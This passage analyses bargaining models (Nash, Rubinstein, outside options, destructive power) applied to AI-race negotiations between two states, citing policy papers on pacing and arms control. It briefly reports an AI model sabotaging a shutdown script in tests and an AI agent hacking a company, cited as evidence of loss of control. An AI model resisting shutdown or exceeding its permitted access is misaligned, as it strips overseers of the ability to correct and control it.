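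Suppose conflict between L and F always divided whatever it did not waste in the same proportions. This theory would then give L 75 and F 25 before any threats, the same three-to-one ratio as their no-deal payoffs of 30 and 10. F's embargo would change the ratio to two to one and raise F's payoff to about 33. Under this theory, a threat helps F only if it takes a larger percentage of L's no-deal payoff than of F's own. A threat that took 5 units from each would make no difference under Nash's formula, but here it would hurt F, whose no-deal payoff is smaller. The theory seems better suited to lawsuits than to embargoes, because legal fees often depend on the amount in dispute, whereas the damage from an embargo depends on trade and need not shrink as the two states settle more of their differences.

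### When value does not transfer one for one

*Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) points out that the game of differences in effect assumes that side payments are possible. States may be able to make them only at a loss. Suppose L can compensate F only with concessions, such as intrusive inspections of its own laboratories, and L loses two units for every unit F gains. Because the solution is independent of units, we can double F's payoffs to make transfers one-for-one again, and every unit that F would lose then counts as two.

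F's embargo would still do 20 units of harm to L, but its harm to F now counts as 10 instead of 5. The net harm is 10, so L loses 5 units and F gains 2.5 in its original units. L's counter-embargo is now worth much more than before. Its harm to F counts as 16 and its harm to L as 6, so it gains L 5 units, enough to cancel F's embargo completely. The general rule is to compare *h* and *c* at the rate at which the sides can trade value in the agreement itself. If that rate changes along the edge of the feasible set, *h* and *c* are not enough to value a threat, because the rate depends on which agreement the sides reach.

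An example from Treutlein shows how much side payments can matter. If two players follow their own interests, each gets 3. If they cooperate, each can get 4. Player 2 also has an action that would reduce player 1 to −3 and player 2 to 2, so *h* is 6 and *c* is 1. With side payments, the threat would raise player 2's payoff from 4 to 6.5 and leave player 1 with 1.5. Without side payments, player 2 can gain only by insisting on another outcome, worth 2 to player 1 and 5 to player 2. The Nash solution is then a lottery that picks this outcome with probability 3/4 and the cooperative outcome otherwise. On average, player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 4.75.

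The threat therefore raises player 2's payoff by only 0.75 but lowers player 1's by 1.5. Player 1 also ends up with less than the 3 it would have had with no threats and no agreement. A large enough threat can also leave the threatened side worse off in this way when value is transferable. F would need a threat with a net harm above 60 to push L's terms below 30, which is L's payoff from the race.

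### Destroying agreements during the talks

In Nash's model, bargainers hurt each other only if the talks fail. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, object that bargainers often do damage during the talks, as when a terrorist kills a hostage after a deadline passes. They model damage that removes possible agreements but leaves the no-deal payoffs unchanged. They describe this as, in a sense, the opposite of Nash's assumption.

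In one example, a firm and its union are negotiating over wages and hours, and each can damage the other's prospects without hurting itself. If the workers stop maintaining the machines, the agreements that are best for management disappear. Management can gradually change the technology so that the plant needs some minimum amount of labour, which removes the agreements that are best for the workers.

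In Dasgupta and Maskin's game, the two sides take turns. On its turn, a side may delete part of the feasible set, up to a small maximum area, and then proposes one of the remaining agreements. If the other side rejects the proposal, it takes the next turn. Both sides prefer to receive a given payoff sooner.

The solution works backwards from the end. Suppose the sides have deleted so many agreements that the remaining payoffs, measured as gains over no deal, form a rectangle. Its outer corner gives both sides the most they can still get, so they agree on it. One turn earlier, the side to move deletes just enough of the other's favourite agreements to leave a rectangle, and the same reasoning applies to every turn before that. Over the whole sequence, each side would delete a strip containing the agreements best for the other. If they can delete equally fast, the strips have equal areas. Both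 sides can foresee this, so the first proposal is the corner of the final rectangle, and the other side accepts it at once.

The line from the threat point to this corner cuts the rectangle in half. The strips outside the rectangle have equal areas, so the line also halves the area of the whole feasible set, which is Dasgupta and Maskin's main result. They also derive this result from axioms, replacing Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with the requirement that deleting strips of equal area makes neither side better off.

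For L and F, the possible gains form a triangle with two sides of 60. The line that halves it gives each state a gain of 30, so the terms are 60 and 40, as in the Nash solution. The rules give different terms when the feasible set is lopsided. In the earlier example, Congress ruled out any agreement that gave F more than 40, and the Nash solution did not change. Dasgupta and Maskin's rule would give L 67.5 and F 32.5, because Congress has already removed the agreements that F liked best and L no longer needs to use its own destructive power on them.

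Dasgupta and Maskin's third theorem covers sides with unequal power to destroy. If L can delete agreements only half as fast as F, the theorem puts the agreement where the line divides the feasible set into areas in the ratio of one to two. In the running example, F would get 40 of the 60 units of surplus, and the terms would be 50 and 50. They say only that the proof is a simple adaptation of the one for equal power. But that proof fixes the ratio of the strips that the two sides would delete, which equals the ratio of the areas on either side of the line only when the powers are equal. If the strips are in the ratio of one to two, F gets about 35 units of the surplus, and the terms are about 55 and 45. On either calculation, destructive power acts like the bargaining weight in the asymmetric Nash solution, except that an analyst could in principle measure it before the talks begin.

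Whether a chip ban works as in Nash's model or as in Dasgupta and Maskin's depends on how many possible agreements it destroys. When L announces that it will cut off F's supply of advanced chips if the talks fail, the ban affects only the threat point, and the (*h* − *c*)/2 rule applies. L might instead impose the ban during the talks and offer to lift it as part of a deal. If F's companies could then carry on where they left off, they would have lost time, but the ban would have removed few possible agreements. If F used the time to build its own chip factories, it would value access to L's chips less. That would weaken one of the best things L can offer in exchange for F's restraint, and might also raise F's no-deal payoff.

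Sabotage during the talks can do both kinds of damage at once. If L wrecks one of F's large data centres, F can expect less from a race, and the two states also lose any agreement that would have put the data centre to use. With transferable value, Nash's formula can take in both effects. If the sabotage lowers F's no-deal payoff by *h* and L's by *c*, and reduces the total value of an agreement by *w*, L's terms change by

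(*h* − *c* − *w*)/2.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the sabotage lowers F's no-deal payoff by 8, leaves L's unchanged, and reduces the total to be divided by 12. Under the deal, L's payoff then falls from 60 to 58 and F's from 40 to 30. If L had only threatened to sabotage the data centre, and F had believed the threat, L would have got 64.

L might still carry out its threat if F doubted that L could. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the bargainers settle at once because each knows exactly what the other can destroy. Dasgupta and Maskin call this feature unrealistic, and they expect that with less knowledge, some destruction would take place before an agreement. They suggest that strikes and other breakdowns may be partly a way for each side to find out what the other can destroy. Destruction often takes time, which might also explain why some breakdowns last so long even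 though the sides could exchange new offers within hours.

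## Which alternatives to a deal improve a side's terms?

In Nash's model the talks consist of a single round of demands, so each side has only one payoff without a deal. But governments can negotiate for years, and a state's position during the talks may be quite different from its position after it gives up on them. Similarly, a striking worker gets strike pay (an *interim payoff*) while the talks go on without agreement, but can take a permanent job at another firm (an *outside option*) only by leaving the talks for good. Economists have often used the other job as the threat point in Nash's formula when they should have used the strike pay.

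### Offers and counter-offers

The distinction comes from the model in Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). One side proposes how to divide a gain, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round. There is no deadline, and a refused offer binds neither side. The sides settle because a gain is worth less to them the later it comes.

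In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, suppose that the race continues during the talks. L then goes on getting payoffs at a rate that would be worth 30 if it lasted forever, and F at a rate worth 10, so they are bargaining over the surplus of 60. Suppose also that a round of delay makes any gain worth 10 percent less. If a proposer can expect to gain *x*, the other side can refuse, become the proposer in the next round and gain *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The proposer has to offer that much and keeps the rest:

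*x* = 60 − 0.9*x*, so *x* ≈ 31.6.

If L makes the first offer, L gets about 61.6 and F about 38.4. If F makes it, L gets about 58.4 and F about 41.6. As the sides exchange offers faster, each loses less from a round of delay, and the advantage of going first shrinks. In the limit, L gets 60 and F gets 40, which is the Nash solution.

Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which neither side relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let *M* be the most, and *m* the least, that a proposer could gain in any such equilibrium. The other side can get at most 0.9*M* by refusing, so the proposer gets at least 60 − 0.9*M*. The other side also gets at least 0.9*m* if it refuses, so the proposer gets at most 60 − 0.9*m*. Subtracting the first bound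 from the second gives *M* − *m* ≤ 0.9(*M* − *m*), which is possible only if *M* and *m* are equal.

In this model, the more patient side gets more of the surplus. If F discounts the future at twice L's rate, L gets two thirds of the surplus and the terms become 70 and 30. The difference in patience explains L's bargaining weight of two thirds, and an analyst could look for that difference before the two states sign anything. The exact terms still depend on the form of the losses from delay. Rubinstein also considered bargainers who lose a fixed amount every round. In that case, the side that loses less per round gets all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference.

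The single prediction also requires that the sides can adjust their concessions in small steps. If L and F could trade only in blocks of 5 units, and each round of delay reduced their gains by 1 percent, any division into such blocks could be an equilibrium, since neither side would give up a block to avoid a 1 percent loss. Chip sales come closer to meeting this requirement than an inspection regime that a state either accepts or rejects.

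### Impatience and the risk of breakdown

Governments may also settle because they fear the talks will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, the bargainers are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal brings a small chance that an outside event will end the talks. Both versions lead to the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes slight, but with different threat points. The threat point for impatient bargainers is what the two sides receive while the talks continue, and for bargainers who fear a breakdown it is what they would receive after one.

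The source of the pressure to settle also determines which of a side's preferences affect its terms. If the talks may collapse, F's risk aversion worsens its terms. If the only pressure is delay, F's terms depend on how much of its share it would give up to get the rest sooner.

Talks between rival states probably involve both kinds of pressure. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show how to combine them. If *d* is a side's interim payoff, *b* its payoff after a breakdown, *r* its yearly discount rate and *λ* the yearly chance of a breakdown, its part of the threat point is

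(*r* · *d* + *λ* · *b*) / (*r* + *λ*).

Suppose F would impose its embargo only after a breakdown, which would leave L with 10 and F with 5. If both states discount at 5 percent a year and the talks have a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, the threat point is (20, 7.5), halfway between the payoffs before a breakdown, (30, 10), and after it, (10, 5). The deal then gives L 56.25 and F 43.75. F gains 3.75 from the threat of an embargo, half of what it gains from the same threat in Nash's model. It would gain less if both governments thought a collapse less likely.

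### When an outside option matters

Now suppose that L can abandon the talks for good and go ahead with its allies alone, which would be worth 55 to L and would still leave F with 10. F can ignore a threat to do this, because L already expects 60 from continuing to talk and would be worse off if it left. It would therefore be a mistake to use 55 as L's part of the threat point, which would raise L's calculated payoff to 72.5.

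If the option is worth 70, L will leave unless it gets at least 70. F will offer 70, because the remaining 30 is more than the 10 it would get alone. F has no reason to offer more, because L cannot get more by leaving, and without the option L would get only 60 by staying. The *outside-option principle* is that an outside option changes the terms only if it is worth more than the side would get anyway, and that the side then gets exactly what the option is worth.

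| Value of L's outside option | Terms under the principle (L, F) | Terms if the option were the threat point (L, F) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 60, 40 | 72.5, 27.5 |
| 60 | 60, 40 | 75, 25 |
| 65 | 65, 35 | 77.5, 22.5 |
| 70 | 70, 30 | 80, 20 |

L therefore gains nothing by raising the value of its option from 40 to 55, but it gains a full unit for each unit above 60. That is twice what it gains under Nash's formula from adding a unit to its no-deal payoff. If L's option were worth more than 60 and F's more than 40, the two would add up to more than 100, and each state would take its option instead of a deal.

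An option that doesn't change L's terms now may still protect L later. Suppose F imposes its embargo during the talks, which would reduce L's terms to 52.5. If L's allies could supply the material, leaving would still be worth 55 to L, and F would have to give L 55. The embargo would then improve F's terms by 5 units instead of 7.5.

### Evidence from experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested two predictions in a bargaining game with alternating offers. In the conventional prediction, the outside option is the threat point and the bargainers split what is left. In the strategic prediction, the option has no effect unless the bargainer would do better by taking it. The strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

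This result changes the interpretation of the later experiment with virtual hens, in which the deal-me-out rule predicted best. Participants earned nothing while they talked and received their no-deal payoffs only when somebody quit or the five minutes ran out. Those payoffs were therefore closer to outside options than to interim payoffs, and the outside-option principle makes the same prediction as deal-me-out when two people have equal interim payoffs. The rule would give L and F 50 each only if they got 30 and 10 by leaving. If they get those payoffs from a race that continues during the talks, the experiment is weaker evidence against terms of 60 and 40.

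The principle does not explain why some of Navarro and Veszteg's subjects accepted equal splits that paid them less than no deal. The problems were more serious in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993), which varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that the talks would end and who moved first, in every combination. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often wasteful. People without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those who had one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ more too.

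These experiments support the direction of the principle better than its exact numbers. They also point to the danger that F might hold out for more than 30 even if L could get 70 by leaving. L might then leave, and the two states would lose the 20 units that an agreement would have added.

### Sanctions in force and sanctions threatened

Chip controls already in force and a race already under way both affect interim payoffs. F's laboratories lack the chips for as long as there is no deal, so F bears the loss whether or not it believes any threat. McGuire's proposal to tighten the controls before bargaining relies on this mechanism. A permanent bloc of L and its allies that shut F out would instead be an outside option, because L could have it only by giving up on an agreement with F.

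A sanction in force can therefore move the terms when a larger threatened one does not. If F's embargo is in place throughout the talks, it reduces L's payoff by 20 and F's by 5, and the deal gives L 52.5 and F 47.5. Suppose F instead leaves trade alone but threatens to leave the talks permanently and cut off more materials, which would make L lose 29 and F lose 5. In Nash's model, where an umpire compels F to carry out its threat, this would gain F 12 units. Without an umpire, F would have to choose to carry out the threat, which would leave it with 5 instead of the 40 it can get by negotiating. L can therefore ignore the threat, and the terms stay at 60 for L and 40 for F.

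F must still want to keep its embargo in place, though, since F loses something every month it lasts and could lift it at any time. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studied bargainers whose actions determine their payoffs in each round without agreement, and found that such a game can have many equilibria. F might maintain the embargo because it expects L to read any relaxation as weakness and offer less. If neither government thought that way, F might do better to lift it. The figure of 52.5 follows if both sides take it for granted that the embargo will continue.

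The same reasoning applies to L's bloc. Threatening to leave the talks and form a bloc with allies, for a payoff of 55, does not improve L's terms. But if L could form the bloc at once and receive 55 for as long as it kept negotiating with F, its interim payoff would rise from 30 to 55 and Nash's formula would give it 72.5. This assumes that the bloc leaves F's interim payoff at 10 and does not reduce the 100 units available from a later deal. States can usually return to negotiations after leaving them, so many arrangements that look like outside options may be interim ones.

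### Where the principle fails

An outside option that L would never choose can still improve its terms if the talks might break down on their own. Suppose a breakdown would leave L in the arrangement with its allies, worth 55, and the yearly chance of a breakdown again equals the discount rate. L's part of the threat point is then 42.5, halfway between 30 and 55, and L gets 66.25 from the deal instead of 60. If the risk of breakdown were the only pressure to settle, L's part of the threat point would be the full 55 and L would get 72.5.

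The timing of an exit also matters. In the standard model, a side can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer, so the other side always has a chance to make an offer that keeps it from leaving. Shaked studied a game in which a side can instead leave just after the other refuses its own offer, as a trader might by hanging up the telephone. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, a "final offer" is believable in some of that game's equilibria but not in others.

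An option that expires can make a final offer believable. Suppose L's allies will wait only until Friday, and joining them is worth 70 to L. If L makes the last offer before the deadline and F refuses, L will join its allies, because it can expect only 60 from further talks, and F will get 10. F should therefore accept almost any offer that gives it more than 10, so L could get nearly 90. If F makes the last offer instead, it can keep L from leaving by offering 70. An option worth 55 would not make L's final offer believable, because L would let the option expire and keep negotiating.

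L's option also has no fixed value if L has to negotiate it. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, model a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the good at 100 and the other at 60, the principle predicts that the first will buy it for 60. Abreu and Manea find that when the bargainers are patient, any price from 50 to 100 can be an equilibrium, and the seller may trade late or with the buyer who values the good less. The principle holds again under added conditions on the bargainers' behavior, including that the seller never approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail. A government might well break that condition by opening talks with a rival mainly to get better terms from its allies.

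Allies with a veto over the deal between L and F would make the terms even harder to predict. In another of Shaked's examples, three players must all consent to a division. If a round of delay destroys no more than half the value, every possible division is an equilibrium.

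## What is the threat point when the alternative is an AI race?

So far we have assumed no-deal payoffs of 30 for L and 10 for F without explaining where they come from. If the alternative to an agreement is an AI race, each payoff is a forecast that combines that government's chance of winning, the value of winning and of losing, and the chance of a disaster that harms both sides.

### What a race is worth to each side

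Suppose that winning is worth 40 units, losing is worth nothing, and L has a 75 percent chance of winning. L then expects 0.75 × 40 = 30 from the race and F expects 0.25 × 40 = 10. These inputs are as illustrative as the payoffs they produce. More generally, let *p* be L's chance of winning, *V* the value of winning, *v* the value of losing, and *z*<sub>L</sub> and *z*<sub>F</sub> the losses that each side expects from a disaster. The no-deal payoffs are

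*d*<sub>L</sub> = *pV* + (1 − *p*)*v* − *z*<sub>L</sub> and *d*<sub>F</sub> = (1 − *p*)*V* + *pv* − *z*<sub>F</sub>,

and the difference between them, which sets the terms, is

*d*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>F</sub> = (2*p* − 1)(*V* − *v*) − (*z*<sub>L</sub> − *z*<sub>F</sub>).

If L's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, the no-deal payoffs become 36 for L and 4 for its rival, and L's payoff from a deal rises from 60 to 66. Each ten-percentage-point increase in L's chance of winning adds 4 units to its payoff from a deal.

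A lead is worth less if winning the race brings little advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. If losing were worth 20 instead of nothing, the no-deal payoffs would be 35 for L and 25 for F, and L would get only 55 from a deal. If F instead expected L to subjugate it, and losing were therefore worth −40 to F, its no-deal payoff would fall to −20 and L would get 75 from a deal.

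L therefore gets better terms if F expects it to be ruthless if it wins. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state with the opposite interest. Only that state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage against its rival, and it wants to show that it would not, because a frightened rival might attack first. A reputation for restraint could therefore be worth having even if it gets L worse terms in the negotiations.

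The lead in months is a poor guide to *p*, because two followers with the same lag can take very different amounts of time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. In the paper's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower runs out of discoveries to absorb as the gap closes, and it needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

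### Shared fear and one-sided fear

A danger that both states fear equally still does not change the terms under the Nash formula. If both expect to lose a further 25 units from a disaster that an agreement would prevent, such as an AI system escaping human control, the surplus rises from 60 to 110 but the terms stay at 60 and 40.

| What the sides expect from a race | L's no-deal payoff | F's no-deal payoff | Surplus | Terms (L, F) |
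|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60, 40 |
| Both expect to lose a further 25 | 5 | −15 | 110 | 60, 40 |
| Only L expects to lose 25 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 47.5, 52.5 |
| Only F expects to lose 25 | 30 | −15 | 85 | 72.5, 27.5 |
| No disaster, L's chance of winning rises to 90% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 66, 34 |

A side gets worse terms if it alone expects the loss. If only L expects it, L gets 47.5 and F gets more, even though L is still more likely to win the race.

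The cost of a catastrophe also cancels out in the model that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that costs both states *C*. If both race, a state with a chance *P* of winning expects

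0.85 × [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *W*)] − 0.15*C*.

The last term is the same for both states, so the leader's advantage is 0.85(2*P* − 1)*W* for any *C*. The factor of 0.85 remains because a catastrophe also destroys the prize, which the leader was more likely to win.

A disaster that would leave both sides equally badly off can therefore lower the leader's no-deal payoff slightly more than the follower's. Suppose the race between L and F has a 25 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves each with −80. L's no-deal payoff falls by 27.5 and F's by 22.5. The surplus is again 110, but L gets 57.5 instead of 60.

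Enough shared fear may prevent the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research proceeds at a fixed pace. When the risk of a common disaster is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible equilibria, and at high risk, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If L and F would hold back even without an agreement, the 25-unit loss no longer belongs in the threat point. Fear makes a deal more valuable only while each government still expects a race without one.

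One-sided fear can also change behaviour. In a case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses out of fear while the follower races. Their formulas can be applied to a winner-takes-all prize, a leader with a 75 percent chance of winning and their moderate setting for technological uncertainty. The leader then pauses, even if the follower races, once a catastrophe would be more than about 0.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower won't pause, even in return for the leader's pause, until that ratio exceeds about 1.6. Between those levels, the leader pauses while the follower races, and the follower's chance of winning rises from 25 to 41 percent. In the running example, that would worsen L's terms by about another 6.5 units.

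An alarmed L therefore has a reason to hide its fear. If F believed that L's no-deal payoff was still 30, L would get 60 instead of 47.5. L could also get 60 by convincing F that the danger was real, since the terms return to 60 and 40 once both expect the same loss. Unlike hiding its fear, persuading F would make F less likely to let the talks fail, because F would gain 55 from a deal instead of 30. But F knows that L benefits from frightening it, so L would need evidence that F could check.

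These results assume that the two governments can hold different beliefs about the same danger and that each knows what the other believes. If F saw that L was afraid, it might reasonably conclude that L knew something F did not, and F would come to share some of the fear. L's fear worsens its terms, but rejecting a deal for that reason would be a mistake. L would get 47.5 from an agreement and expects only 5 without one, so it would gain 42.5, more than the 30 it would gain if it were not afraid.

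### Should the leader bargain now?

American analysts disagree about whether Washington should seek limits on AI at all. McGuire, who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to widen its lead first. He expects that if China faced a wide and growing gap, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI and keep its promises for fear of detection and reprisal. He opposes loosening the export controls. He also opposes waiting for a crisis to change Beijing's mind, although he notes that Washington and Moscow signed their first crisis-communication and test-ban agreements only nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

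A longer lead would improve L's terms, but waiting for it has a price. If tighter controls raised L's chance of winning from 75 to 90 percent, L would gain 6 units. Suppose there was a chance *q* that the race would end in disaster before L could sign, leaving L with −80. Ignoring what L earns in the meantime, waiting pays only if

66(1 − *q*) − 80*q* > 60,

which requires *q* to be below about 4 percent. McGuire does not estimate this risk. His comparison with 1962 also fits the result about shared fear, since a crisis that frightened both superpowers would have made agreement more valuable to both.

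In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any agreement. They argue that China favours restraint because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American law would hold American companies to the rules. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want Washington to deny China chips, cloud access and talent, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

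Their argument is strongest on cheating. If L paused while F secretly raced, and F had a 41 percent chance of winning, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, L would expect about 23.5 units, less than the 30 it expects from an open race. L should therefore refuse an agreement that it expects F to break undetected. Much depends on how quickly L would notice, and Gan's estimate that a halted leader stays ahead for 12 months suggests that L might have time to respond.

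The claim that restraint favours China because China is behind is weaker. In the running example, F is behind and gains 30 units from a deal, but so does L. F's gain would have to be L's loss only if both cared only about their relative position, and then there would be no surplus. Dodge and Hochberg's own article describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Losing control of a more powerful system could harm both countries, which is a reason to doubt that they care only about relative position. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that Western control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If that is right, L's advantage will shrink, and L should bargain while it still has it.

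The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September dialogue, argues that Washington should at least ask whether Beijing would consider slowing the most advanced AI development. It argues that self-interest would be enough without trust, because the Communist Party wants to stay in power and an uncontrolled AI could threaten its rule. The think tank believes Beijing probably sees this danger as coming mainly from an American laboratory rushing out a new model under competitive pressure. Its proposals include a working group on pacing, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and an emergency channel, which the two governments agreed to set up later that month.

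If Beijing fears American laboratories more than Washington does, F is the alarmed side and L should get better terms. The Center for American Progress infers Beijing's fear from the party's interests and from a speech in which President Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but this evidence is thin. American alarm is easier to see, since more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for international efforts to pace development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may have been making a sincere forecast or trying not to look eager, and under the model he would say the same thing in either case.

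The think tank also suggests opening the talks with a technical briefing on an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. The briefing could turn a one-sided fear into a shared one, because Chinese experts could question the evidence.

Another of its proposals is for both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control, and it argues that this would benefit the United States even if China published nothing. The model supports this. If the research reduced each side's expected loss from 25 units to 15, the surplus would fall from 110 to 90, but the terms would stay at 60 and 40. L would lose no bargaining power and would be safer if the talks failed.

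### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In the running example, the surplus stays at 60 when L's odds improve, because the race is worth 40 units in total whichever state is more likely to win. If the states dislike risk, however, the surplus does depend on the odds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. The winner of a race would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each state values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

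If each state has an even chance of winning, the race is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal therefore has to give them just over 200 units in total, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. If one state has a 95 percent chance of winning, it needs about 6,310 units to accept a deal, and the surplus falls to 3,688. At 99 percent, the surplus is 879.

Forethought concludes that the states should settle early even if one is already ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, and news next year will move this to either 65 or 95 percent with equal probability. The surplus is about 8,410 today. It would be about 9,580 if the chance fell to 65 percent and 3,690 if it rose to 95 percent, an average of about 6,630. Waiting reduces the surplus on average because a 15-point move towards certainty lowers it by more than a 15-point move towards even odds raises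 it. The argument holds only if both governments agree on the odds and have already taken account of everything they expect to happen.

Forethought thinks that if the two states would split the surplus equally whenever they settled, the leader may still have reason to hold out, but the follower could pay it to settle early. Under the Nash solution, the leader needs no such payment in this example. It gets about 7,850 units by settling now, while waiting for the news is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 7,750. The follower has much more to lose from waiting, since it gets about 2,150 units by settling now and waiting is worth about 1,500.

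McGuire's plan is harder to fit into this argument because it would deliberately change the odds by tightening export controls. If tighter controls raised the American chance of winning from 75 to 90 percent, the surplus would shrink from 8,990 to 6,016, but the American share of the resources under the Nash solution would rise from about 74 to 88 percent. If Beijing already expects the controls to tighten, however, it has lowered its estimate of its own chances, and Washington can ask for better terms now.

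Forethought's numbers also weaken McGuire's claim that no effective agreement is possible while China thinks it can catch up. If each government were 90 percent sure that it would win, each would demand 3,981 units, and the total of 7,962 would still leave something to divide. Both would reject an even split only if each was more than about 92.5 percent sure of winning. An agreement can survive this much overconfidence because Forethought assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. A government that expected to be comfortable in second place would demand more.

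### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Forethought's deal requires the winner of a race to hand over resources that it might by then be strong enough to keep. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), looks instead for an agreement that neither side would want to break at any stage. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

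In their model, two states can pay for research in each period. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, which are larger for a state that has knowledge its rival lacks. Any discovery at the frontier might also turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting cost. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

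Under the agreement, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both go back to what they would have done without an agreement, usually a race. While the agreement holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that the follower's research would have caused.

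If the immediate benefits of AI are small, a follower that is far enough behind stops racing, with or without an agreement. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If the immediate benefits are larger, the follower would race however far behind it was, and an agreement may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the agreement works only when the follower is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing because the follower is unlikely to catch up.

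The Goldilocks effect occurs when discoveries are frequent, each has only a small chance of being transformative, the immediate benefits are moderate and the stakes of the race are high. High stakes matter because they make the leader willing to share with a more distant follower. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader would not share at any gap. If the immediate benefits are too large, no gap leads to sharing.

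This result suggests that widening the lead before bargaining could undermine an agreement. In Nash's model, an umpire enforces the agreement, so F gets half the surplus however far behind it is. Without an umpire, L keeps its promise because F can rejoin the race. If L's lead grows too large, L may no longer have a reason to share, and a follower that would still race then has no reason to hold back.

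It also explains why technology can work when money doesn't. If L paid F to stop research, the gap between them would grow with every discovery, and L would eventually have no reason to keep paying. F would foresee this and rejoin the race before the gap became too wide. L would foresee that and stop paying even earlier, so the arrangement could fail from the start. Payments can still work if discoveries come slowly enough.

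Stafford and Trager tested whether the agreement could hold if one side could not observe the other. When the follower can do research in secret, it sometimes gains by cheating, and the leader then refuses to share. But an agreement remains possible if transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or damaging, because the follower then expects to lose more from secret research than it gains. When the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of sharing, although a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing new to share and end the deal.

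They compare their agreement with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts asked other countries to give up nuclear weapons and offered little in return. Several of those countries could have built weapons within a decade, and they insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, which the final treaty promised. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

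Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history, because some of the technology and trained staff from the earlier Atoms for Peace programme ended up in weapons programmes. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies linking civilian assistance to a greater chance of pursuing weapons, though one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The danger may be greater with AI, since anything useful enough to persuade China to stop its most advanced research would probably also help it resume that research.

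The model also requires a large sacrifice from the follower, which must let the leader reach transformative AI first and accept the harm of losing. A major power might accept this only if it expected the winner to show restraint. Stafford and Trager also leave out sabotage and war, either of which could give even a distant follower bargaining power.

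## When is a threat to retaliate believed?

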